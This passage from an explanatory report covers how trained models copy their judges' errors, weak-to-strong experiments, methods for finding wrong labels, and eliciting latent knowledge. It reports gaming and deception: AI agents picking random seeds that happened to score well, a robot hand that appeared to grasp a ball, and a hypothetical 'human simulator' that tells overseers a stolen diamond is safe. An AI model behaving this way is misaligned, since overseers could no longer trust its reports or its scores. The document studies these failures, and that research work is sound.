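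The same number of errors does more damage when they all fall on cases the student can recognise, as with the raters who misjudged questions about drugs.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra confidence term.

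No developer would write the rater's verdict into the question, but a model that has read a great deal of human writing may be able to predict it anyway. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at this. A model that gives the answer its judge would give is called a *human simulator*. Burns and colleagues' ordinary experiments may underestimate the danger of producing one, because nobody had trained the students to predict what small language models would say.

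### How much of the error is copied?

In an online discussion of these results, one critic estimated how much copying costs. On a typical language task, going by the published charts, the teacher is right about 60% of the time. The student agrees with it on about 90% of those questions and on about 70% of the ones the teacher gets wrong. Since these are yes-or-no questions, the student's errors are

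$$0.10 \times 60\% + 0.70 \times 40\% = 6\% + 28\% = 34\%$$

On this estimate, the student gets 34 questions in 100 wrong and shares 28 of those mistakes with its teacher. The critic concluded that copying the teacher's mistakes was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

Another participant objected that this would be true only if the student would have answered all 28 questions correctly without copying. Some questions are hard, and models built in similar ways will often get the same ones wrong. When the teacher and the student are about the same size, they make very similar predictions, but the student would have made most of the errors they share even if it had learned from correct labels.

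The ceiling gives a way to separate the two causes. In the most unequal pairing, the median student recovered about a quarter of the gap. If that applies here, a teacher at 60% and a student at 66% imply a ceiling of

$$60\% + \frac{66\% - 60\%}{0.25} = 84\%$$

A student trained on correct labels would still have got 16 questions in 100 wrong, which suggests that the teacher's faulty labels explain about 18 of the student's 34 errors. That is about half, which is still a lot, but less than four fifths. The estimate is rough because it combines medians with numbers read off charts.

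Copying also seems to affect a student's answers more than its internal representation of the task. After training students on the teachers' labels, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the students' internal activity. The classifier was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for one fitted to the original model, so training on faulty labels had apparently made the right answers easier to extract. Full training on correct labels reached 82%.

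### Mistakes that don't fit

A student model can be unable to learn its teacher's mistake, or able to learn it only by getting other things wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the second case with a crude teacher that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label.

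A student that only counts words can match every label by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It has then learned only the rule, including its mistakes. Another student starts from SentenceBERT, a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. This student does better than the rule on reviews that contain either word, and reasonably well on reviews that contain neither.

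The rule wrongly labels the sentence "It is incredible that anyone paid to see this" as positive. Sentences with similar meanings include other complaints about wasted money, and many of those contain "horrible" and have the correct label. A student that treats similar sentences alike can't reproduce the mistake without also getting the other complaints wrong, which would increase its training loss.

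Lang and colleagues call this condition *expansion*. Let $U$ be any sufficiently large group of wrongly labelled reviews and $N(U)$ all their neighbours. Expansion requires

$$P(N(U) \mid \text{correctly labelled}) > c \cdot P(U \mid \text{wrongly labelled})$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose the rule is wrong on 10% of reviews and $c$ is 0.8. A student that copied half of the mistakes would match 5% more of the labels. But more than 40% of the correctly labelled reviews would be neighbours of those mistakes, so a student that always labelled neighbours alike would get at least 36% of all reviews wrong. Copying would be a very bad bargain. Their proof also covers students that only usually label neighbours alike, and it assumes that the teacher is right on more than half of the items in each class.

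The condition fails when a mislabelled example's neighbours have the same wrong label. If raters prefer the falsely reassuring answer to most questions about drug interactions, the questions most like a mislabelled one are mislabelled too, so the student can copy the mistake without fitting those similar questions any worse.

Li and Cai calculate what happens when a student can't represent a mistake at all. Suppose the student can recognise an essay's length but not its irony, and irony matters enough that ignoring it adds 2 to the student's average squared error. Two teachers each have an average squared error of 5, but one mostly misjudges irony and the other mostly misjudges length.

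| | Teacher's error about length | Teacher's error about irony | Teacher's total | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misjudges irony | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Mostly misjudges length | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The student copies all of the error about length and none of the error about irony, and adds 2 of its own. It therefore does worse than the teacher that errs about length and better than the one that errs about irony, although the two teachers are equally accurate.

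If the student can also recognise irony, its own error disappears, but it can now represent everything its teacher gets wrong, so it inherits the full error of 5 from either teacher. The extra ability makes it worse with the teacher that misjudges irony and better with the one that misjudges length, but it beats neither. This assumes a linear student that fits its labels as closely as it can, with unlimited data. Real students that beat their teachers must therefore have some other advantage, such as useful knowledge from earlier training or too little training to learn every mistake.

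*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives similar theoretical results for linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the random noise in its data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth that noise out. If the teacher's penalty is too large, the teacher consistently underestimates the effects it was meant to learn, and the paper proves that no student trained with the same kind of penalty can outperform it. The paper also describes a more hopeful case, in which the student learns the easy part of a task from the teacher and already knows the hard part from earlier training.

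*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it approximates the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly the average prediction of many plausible versions of that teacher. Averaging removes the mistakes peculiar to one version but keeps those common to all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that the student filters out random variation in the teacher's labels, but that whatever the teacher is structurally unable to learn limits the student's performance.

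A student can improve greatly on its teacher when the teacher is weaker only because it is smaller. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple kind of network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error fell to a tenth, the student's would fall to a hundredth. With other tasks or stopping times, the same kind of student doesn't improve on its teacher at all. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a student with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but may lose accuracy if training continues. Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in language models.

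### Why simple human biases are the hard case

Small language models make many of their mistakes because they lack ability, and a larger model may find no simple pattern in those mistakes. Some human biases, such as preferring the longer answer, are much simpler, and any model that writes well can surely recognise length, lists and flattery. In Li and Cai's analysis, a student inherits errors of this kind in full. Expansion won't protect the student either if raters usually prefer the padded answer on some type of question, because similar questions will have the same wrong verdict.

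Using a larger student may not reduce the errors it copies from human raters. Larger students copied fewer mistakes from small language models, but larger models are probably also better at predicting people. A student could imitate a rater's taste for numbered lists more easily than a small model's confusion about chess.

The student's earlier training offers some protection. A language model's earlier training data includes plenty of advice against padding, and the model may follow that advice before it learns that its raters reward length. But students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions, so the protection may not last long when the bias is simple. A developer would also need trusted labels to know when to stop training.

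In Burns and colleagues' length test, every label on the longest questions was wrong, which is a more severe error than most real biases cause. Raters who overvalue length only slightly would mislead a student mainly when the answers being compared are close in quality, as in the earlier half-point example.

### Biased teachers and newer experiments

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely on misleading cues. In its example, most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may rely partly on the background and mistake a cow in a desert for a camel.

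They found that the student's success depends on the share of unusual photographs in the data that trained the teacher, $\eta_\ell$, and in the data that the teacher then labels for the student, $\eta_u$. In their model, the student always beats the teacher when the shares are equal and there are enough labels. When the shares differ, the student may not beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$ grows. A developer who adds many unusual photographs to the student's training set, hoping to reduce the bias, could therefore shrink the student's advantage, presumably because the teacher labels those photographs badly.

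Experiments with real image classifiers agreed with the theory. Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, which consistently improved results across ten teacher-student pairs. But a student can outperform a biased teacher and still rely on the background more than it should.

Newer experiments on reward modelling look better than those of 2023, although the gaps between teacher and student were smaller. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1 to 2 billion. They used two families of models and six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Students trained in the ordinary way beat their teachers in nine of 12 cases on new examples from their training dataset, and averaged only about 1 point below the ceiling.

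On other datasets measuring the same quality, the students averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling. Le and colleagues present this as a hidden weakness of weak-to-strong training, but in their own comparison only about 1.2 of those points came from the teachers' labels. The students would have lost the rest even if they had learned from the original dataset's correct labels. One likely reason is that the datasets differ in who judged the answers and by what standards.

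The loss due to the teachers' labels fell to about 0.2 points when students were penalised for letting their internal representations drift far from those of the original model. This suggests that students copy fewer of their teachers' errors when they keep more of what they had already learned. As in 2023, however, the labels treated as correct were the datasets' own preference labels, so the test can't detect a bias in those labels.

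The largest gains came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because the agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and Wen and colleagues caught them picking random seeds that happened to score well. However, the best method also worked on datasets about checking mathematics and computer code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's own untrained judgement was much weaker.

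Several of the agents' methods use the student's preferences to decide which labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the teacher's confidence and the student's preference before training to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each comparison, then adjusts the label accordingly. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The model's preferences before training were too weak to correct many labels, although Wen and colleagues suspect a better way of asking for them might have helped.

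A student model that makes no confident predictions of its own can't correct its teacher this way, and one that shares the judges' bias would confirm their mistakes.

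## Can wrong labels be found by inspecting the trained model?

Inspecting a trained model can reveal many wrong labels if most labels on similar cases are right. Even a model that has learned to repeat its judges' mistakes often retains traces of which labels didn't fit the rest. But these traces only show that a label is unusual. If most judges made the same mistake, the right labels are the unusual ones and may look like errors. Influence functions and a search method called BiasScope can find common mistakes too, but they need to be given correct answers to compare against.

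### When the model has learned the mistake

Wrong labels can be sought by looking for those that differ from the trained model's predictions or have high loss, but this works only early in training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the noisiest version, about 40% of the labels are wrong. After two passes through the data, the classifier's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%. The classifier had learned to predict almost all of the wrong labels, so its loss was low on both wrong and right labels.

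The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two passes and 0.76 after 40. Developers who save an early copy of their model can therefore find most random mistakes with little effort, but someone who receives only the finished model can't.

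A trained model's earlier layers may be more useful than its predictions for finding wrong labels. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, argue that a network's last layers are the most likely to memorise wrong labels. They take the network's representation of each medical image from just before the final layer, estimate how these representations are distributed in each class, and flag an image if it fits the other class much better. Their estimate can ignore outliers only if they make up less than half of a class.

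A reward model's equivalent of the loss is the gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers. One method in *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of ways to clean preference data, trains eight reward models on the same data, averages their gaps, and treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as wrong. The developer has to choose how many pairs to treat as wrong. The study tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result, but a developer without a trusted test could not tell which result was best.

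### Predictions from models that never saw the label

A model can't memorise a label it wasn't trained on. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore look for errors by dividing the data into parts and predicting the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. If a photograph is labelled "dog" but a model trained without that photograph gives "cat" a high probability, the label is suspect.

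The confidence threshold differs by class. For class $j$, the threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the models give to $j$ on items labelled $j$. Suppose the average is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for cats, because cats are harder to recognise. A photograph labelled "dog" counts as a probable cat if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.65. A photograph labelled "cat" with a 0.65 probability of being a dog does not count as an error, because the threshold for dogs is 0.9.

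The method found errors in well-known datasets, including an estimated 645 photographs of missiles in ImageNet that had the broader label "projectile". But its theory assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class. Leopards may be mislabelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard must have the same chance of being mislabelled "jaguar". Preference data usually break this assumption because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). A bias towards longer responses also breaks it, because the chance of a mistake then depends on the responses' lengths.

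Confident learning tests whether a label is correct by comparing it with a prediction based on the other labels, which usually come from the same judges. This can go wrong, as in the earlier drug example, where 550 of the 1,000 drug comparisons had wrong labels and the other 9,000 comparisons had none. A good model trained without a particular drug label would still predict that raters choose the falsely reassuring answer, so it would give the wrong labels a probability of 0.55 and the 450 right ones only 0.45.

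If the model is almost certain about the ordinary pairs, the threshold is about 0.95, so confident learning flags nothing. If a developer instead ranks the labels from least to most probable, the 450 right drug labels come first. Checking the top 450 would turn up no errors, and reversing them automatically would make every drug label wrong. Yet the ranking's AUC would be

$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 450} \approx 0.95$$

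because each wrong label still looks more suspect than the 9,000 ordinary ones. A high AUC over a whole dataset can therefore hide a complete failure on the one group where judges are biased. The same would happen with the reward gap, which ranks pairs in the same order as the model's probability for the recorded choice.

Detectors like this can also mistake rare cases for errors. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), Chibane, George and colleagues made a small dataset with 90% of examples in one class and 10% in the other, and mislabelled five in each. An ordinary detector gave its lowest trust scores to the smaller class, because the model was less confident there. After they adjusted the model's confidence to match how often it was right, the detector flagged examples from both classes. In preference data, a minority's honest votes might look like errors for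 the same reason. For instance, the votes of poorer students who want to hear about Pell Grants would be hard to predict from everyone else's.

People and confident learning don't always agree on which labels are doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised. Chaudhry and colleagues found that it missed many label errors in medical images, though most of the labels it flagged were indeed wrong.

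### Where the gradient points

Li and colleagues' *label-swap audit* looks for wrong labels using a finished model, without training any others. It uses the gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, the loss would change as each weight changes. Once a model has learned an example's label, the gradient for that example is close to zero, but Li and colleagues found that it is still spread differently across the weights for right and wrong labels.

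The audit first computes the gradient $g_i(y)$ for example $i$ with label $y$, using only certain layers in the last four blocks of the network. It then takes the size of each entry and divides by the total:

$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y) \rVert_1}$$

The result, called the gradient allocation, records each weight's share of the gradient but not the gradient's overall size. Next, the audit averages the allocations of all the examples with each label $c$ to get a typical pattern $\mu_c$. It measures how well an example fits a label by

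$$m_i(y) = \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_y\big) - \max_{c \neq y} \cos\big(q_i(y), \mu_c\big)$$

Here cos is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. Finally, the audit swaps the example's label $y_i$ for the closest other label $a_i$, recomputes the gradient and flags the example if

$$m_i(a_i) > m_i(y_i)$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". The photograph activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, but the label produces the error signal for dogs. This combination matches neither the typical cat nor the typical dog. When the audit changes the label to "cat", the activations and the error signal both match the typical cat, so the fit improves and the audit flags the original label.

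On the noisiest human labels, the audit's AUC was 0.94–0.96 across two kinds of network, after the networks learned 99–100% of the wrong labels. With the better network, the audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels in a sample of 5,000, and 97% of its flags were correct. The table compares AUCs for finished models. In the two rows with confused classes, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class, such as "truck" to "automobile".

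| Labels | Share wrong | Loss | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest human labels | 39% | 0.757 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels for 100 classes | 41% | 0.799 | 0.925 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes confused | 20% | 0.809 | 0.919 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes confused | 40% | 0.590 | 0.691 | 0.935 |
| Text, average of nine settings | 37–40% | 0.564 | – | 0.723 |

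On human labels, confident learning did about as well as the audit but required training four more models. The audit did much better when the mistakes were concentrated on one similar class, which is encouraging because judges' mistakes also tend to follow a pattern.

The results for text are much weaker. Li and colleagues trained three language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, to classify news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences or questions. The audit still beat every other test that used only the finished model, but its average AUC was 0.723. In eight of the nine settings it flagged only about 1–12% of the examples, although nearly 40% had wrong labels, so a developer who used the flagged share to estimate the error rate would greatly underestimate it.

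The audit also did worse on mistakes that are easy to make. In CIFAR-100N, it caught 54% of the wrong labels that named something unrelated, but only 28% of those that named something similar, such as another kind of tree. In another dataset, it caught 39% of the errors on images that at least 90% of annotators had labelled correctly, but only 11–18% of the errors on harder images. Judges are most likely to share a mistake on these harder images.

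### What if the wrong label is the usual one?

The audit treats the typical example with each label as correct, so it matters whether the typical label is right. Wherever Li and colleagues added errors, the right label remained the most common in every class. In the noisiest of these tests, 60% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, but the errors were spread over nine classes, so 40% of cats were still labelled "cat" and only about 7% had each wrong label. In the tests with confused classes, 60% of the examples in each affected class kept their right label.

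Li and colleagues report error rates for the human labels across whole datasets, and these never exceed about 41%. A wrong label could still have been the most common one in a few difficult classes, but no experiment was designed to test that case.

The test on confused classes, which swapped the labels of 40% of cats and 40% of dogs, suggests what would happen if most labels were wrong. If the rate had been 60%, most cats would have been labelled "dog" and most dogs "cat". Neither the network nor the audit uses the meaning of these words, so exchanging the two names would not affect the result. With the names exchanged, this is the original experiment, except that the 40% of labels counted as wrong are the ones that were actually correct.

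The audit would therefore still flag the less common label, which is now the correct one. It would report that at most about 40% of the cat and dog labels were wrong, when 60% were, and nearly every label it flagged would be correct. Its AUC on these photographs would fall from 0.99 to 0.01. This is another form of the earlier problem of a shared bias, because two different sets of correct labels produce the same data.

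One-way mistakes might be easier to find. If 60% of trucks had the label "automobile" but no automobile had the label "truck", every example labelled "truck" would still be a truck. A mislabelled truck could fit that group well after its label was swapped to "truck", so the audit might flag it even though most trucks were mislabelled. As more trucks were mislabelled, the audit would have fewer correct examples to compare with, and if all of them were, it would have none.

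It is also unclear how the audit would work on preference comparisons. Photographs labelled "cat" have a lot in common, but pairs labelled "the first answer is better" may have almost nothing in common if developers shuffle the answers. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" suit the method better. If moderators wrongly approved most reassuring answers about drugs, the audit might catch them because they resemble other unsafe answers, or miss them because the model has learned that reassurance about drugs is safe. Nobody has tested the audit on this kind of mistake, where most of a small group is mislabelled within a class that is otherwise labelled correctly.

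### Influence functions need a standard to start from

The influence functions described earlier avoid using the majority as the standard, because they measure each judgement's effect on a separate validation set. If judgement $i$ counted slightly more in training, the model's error on that set would change at the rate

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient for that judgement, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient for the validation set, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. A positive number marks the judgement as suspect.

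*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) reports a simple test in which a network learned to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after 20% of the 9s had been relabelled as 4s. The researchers measured each training label's influence on the test images that the network got wrong. One threshold on this influence caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the others. The labelling errors all ran in one direction, as a judge's bias does, but the researchers needed correct test labels to identify the network's mistakes.

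The experiments by Min and colleagues are closer to ordinary RLHF. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH and changed the labels in a random fifth of them to always favour the longer answer, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. In a second set of 15,000, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic answer. They then trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and used influence functions to look for the reversed labels.

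Influence functions had an AUC of 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with at most about 0.62 for methods based on the reward model's confidence or on similarity between examples. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more helpful, and treated a label as wrong if GPT-4o disagreed. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions detected 5.3% more of the reversed labels for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy. A current model might do better than GPT-4o, but it would replace the raters' standard with its own, and AI judges have biases too.

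With an AUC of 0.800, catching 80% of the labels reversed for length would mean wrongly flagging about a third of the rest. In a dataset of this size, a developer would have to check about 5,500 comparisons to find fewer than 800 reversed ones.

The method also found mistakes that Min and colleagues had not added. They applied it to the original labels and had four people, two of them co-authors, judge the 100 most suspect comparisons without seeing the labels. The four considered 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 a tie, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. The most suspect labels were clearly worse than average in the judgement of these four people, who could share some biases with the original raters.

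### The validation set decides which bias appears

Min and colleagues built the validation set for length without experts. They took the 2,629 comparisons in which the raters had preferred the shorter answer from a held-out part of the same dataset.

Repeating the search with the other held-out comparisons, in which raters had preferred the longer answer, lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.202. The two figures add up to almost 1, so changing the validation set nearly reversed the ranking, and labels that had looked harmful now looked helpful even though the training data were the same. Influence functions measure which labels conflict with the validation set, and a conflict is evidence of a wrong label only if the developer has reason to trust that set.

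A random validation set from the same raters is not enough to reveal a bias they share. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used 100 random comparisons from the held-out part of its own crowd-labelled dataset. Such a set can help find careless mistakes, but if most raters overvalue length, training labels without that bias may look harmful.

Min and colleagues found that a small validation set was enough, with about 50 comparisons for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy. The set has to resemble the training data, since a set of concise answers from HelpSteer2 gave an AUC of only 0.620. It must also cover the bias being looked for. Even 50 well-chosen comparisons about length would be unlikely to expose the raters' mistakes about drug interactions, unless those mistakes also involved length.

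A one-sided validation set can replace one bias with another. When Min and colleagues reversed the most suspect 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model, its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on comparisons where people preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 45% to 38% where they preferred the longer one. These two groups make up all 6,121 held-out comparisons, so overall accuracy was about 47% before the change and 49% after, no better than guessing in either case. The reward model had learned to favour shorter answers, but these figures don't show that it had become better at recognising good ones.

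### Looking for biases nobody has named

The remaining difficulty is finding a bias that nobody thought to include in a validation set. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such biases in AI judges. The method examines the judge's behaviour, not its weights or training labels, so it could also be applied to a reward model if another model supplied the explanations.

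BiasScope starts with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer to appeal to one of the biases while trying to keep it wrong. The judge model then compares the answers and explains its choice. When the judge chooses wrongly, BiasScope prompts it to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher uses these explanations to suggest new biases.

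BiasScope then tests each suggestion on JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to appeal to the suggested bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than it did with the original answers, BiasScope adds the bias to its list and starts another round. It counts mistakes using JudgeBench's labels, which record whether an answer is objectively correct rather than which answer people like.

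Lai and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. The newly found biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that exactly match a source's wording, even when another answer is equally good.

Some of these biases may not be real. BiasScope accepts a suggested bias if the error rate rises at all. With 620 pairs, an error rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2 points, so some suggestions could pass by chance. Rewriting may also make a wrong answer more persuasive in ways unrelated to the suggested bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two rewritten answers, but BiasScope compares a rewritten answer with an original.

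Length may explain part of the effect too. On a different benchmark, rewriting raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to their original length. This removed most of the increase, but because some remained, they conclude that length was not the main cause. Cutting an answer short can also make it obviously worse, so the test can't show whether the error rate fell because the answers were shorter or because they were worse.

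BiasScope can find an unexpected bias only if it causes mistakes on questions with known answers. A judge that prefers fashionable jargon may choose a wrong proof, and BiasScope could then detect the preference. The same judge's verdict on the necklace question can't count as a mistake, because that question has no correct answer. The search could still suggest what to look for in such cases, since a judge that favours jargon in proofs may also favour it in advice about jewellery.

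Finding a bias in a trained model doesn't prove that it came from the judgements. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic-HH with some of the labels swapped at random. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. Swapping half of the labels removed all information about which answer was better, but the correlation rose to 0.39. Random labels can't teach a preference for length, so it must have come from the model or the training process.

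## Does a model know, and will it say, that its judges were wrong?

A language model is trained on far more text than any of its judges has read, so it may contain the right answer to a question they got wrong. Training on their judgements does not reward it for stating that answer. Researchers can sometimes recover this knowledge without human labels, but their methods often pick up whatever is most prominent in the data, which may not be the truth. When asked about their own tendencies, ordinary models give mostly generic and flattering answers. Models given extra training to report on themselves disclose much more, though one such training method also produces many false confessions.

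"Knowing" here means only that the information is in the model and affects its predictions, whether or not it ever appears in an answer.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if the AI took a given sequence of actions. People say which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

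Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video would look perfect. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, because it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

One remedy is to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead.

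Whenever people are right, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But when a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator because it copies the mistakes. In the earlier drug example, raters chose the falsely reassuring answer 55% of the time. A simulator that gives this choice a probability of 0.55 has an average loss of 0.69. A direct translator that is 90% sure the correct warning is better has an average loss of 1.31. Training would therefore push the translator towards simulating the raters, even though it started with the right answer. Biased judgements make the problem harder, but Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because they consider it unsolved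 even when every training label is right.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches.

One approach rewards a reporter for giving different answers about a safe diamond and a stolen one when the videos look the same. A human simulator can't do this, because it answers from the video alone. But a reporter could earn the reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video.

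Developers could also penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch, the simulator's answer suddenly changes from "gone" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same. But the predictor might store its knowledge in a form where a tiny change, like adding the word "not" to a sentence, makes a large difference to the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then also seem to change abruptly.

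The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it finds even one plausible counterexample. Some of the rejected methods might still work on real models.

### Predicting people or modelling the world

Christiano had drawn a similar contrast in 2015 between two systems that label videos. One predicts the label a person would choose, and the other learns how descriptions correspond to videos, roughly as a person does. Suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it "apple". The first system will answer "apple" if it predicts that the person would take the money, while the second has no basis for that label. Christiano suggested that a search for short programs would tend to find the first kind of system, and a search for small circuits the second.

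People who share the worry in Yudkowsky's item 20 expect training to favour the first kind. They point to a 2017 example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot hand trained on human ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. They argue that predicting what fools people should be even easier for a model that has read so much about people on the internet.

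Optimists reply that the robot learned everything from ratings, whereas a language model learns most of its abilities from text and ratings then adjust it only slightly. It may therefore keep answering from what it knows about the subject instead of what it knows about the rater. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano writes that many optimists expect sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly if developers find the right training strategy. He had avoided the simplest strategy because he feared it would teach a model to say whatever people would say.

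Both sides could be partly right, since the same model might answer from its own knowledge on most subjects and imitate its raters where their verdicts repeatedly contradict that knowledge. The weak-to-strong experiments fit this, because students often did better than their teachers but quickly learned the teachers' mistakes when those followed an obvious pattern.

### Labelling data without judges

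If a model already knows the answers, developers might be able to do without judges. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), which looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense to a model with no training beyond its initial training on text. They score a set of labelled examples $D$ by

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D)$$

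The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how confidently the model can predict each label $y_i$ on item $x_i$ after seeing all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every item the same label could produce a high score.

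For example, the claims to be labelled might be "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", along with the reverse of each. In each pair, one claim must be true and the other false, so there are four possible labellings. A model that has learned what "harmless" means will predict the labels from one another most easily when honesty and correct code are both labelled as more harmless.

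The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, has the model predict its label from the existing ones, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on different labels. In the Alpaca row, which concerns helpful and harmless answers, each reference label is one human rater's choice. In the other rows, the reference labels are those that Wen and colleagues treated as correct.

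| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The blog-post task is the clearest case of a model having knowledge that its judges lack. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time, so training the model on their labels would have left much of its ability unused.

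The Alpaca test used the majority vote of four human raters as the correct answer. ICM may therefore have avoided individual raters' mistakes, but this test, like the weak-to-strong tests on reward modelling, can't detect a bias that the raters share.

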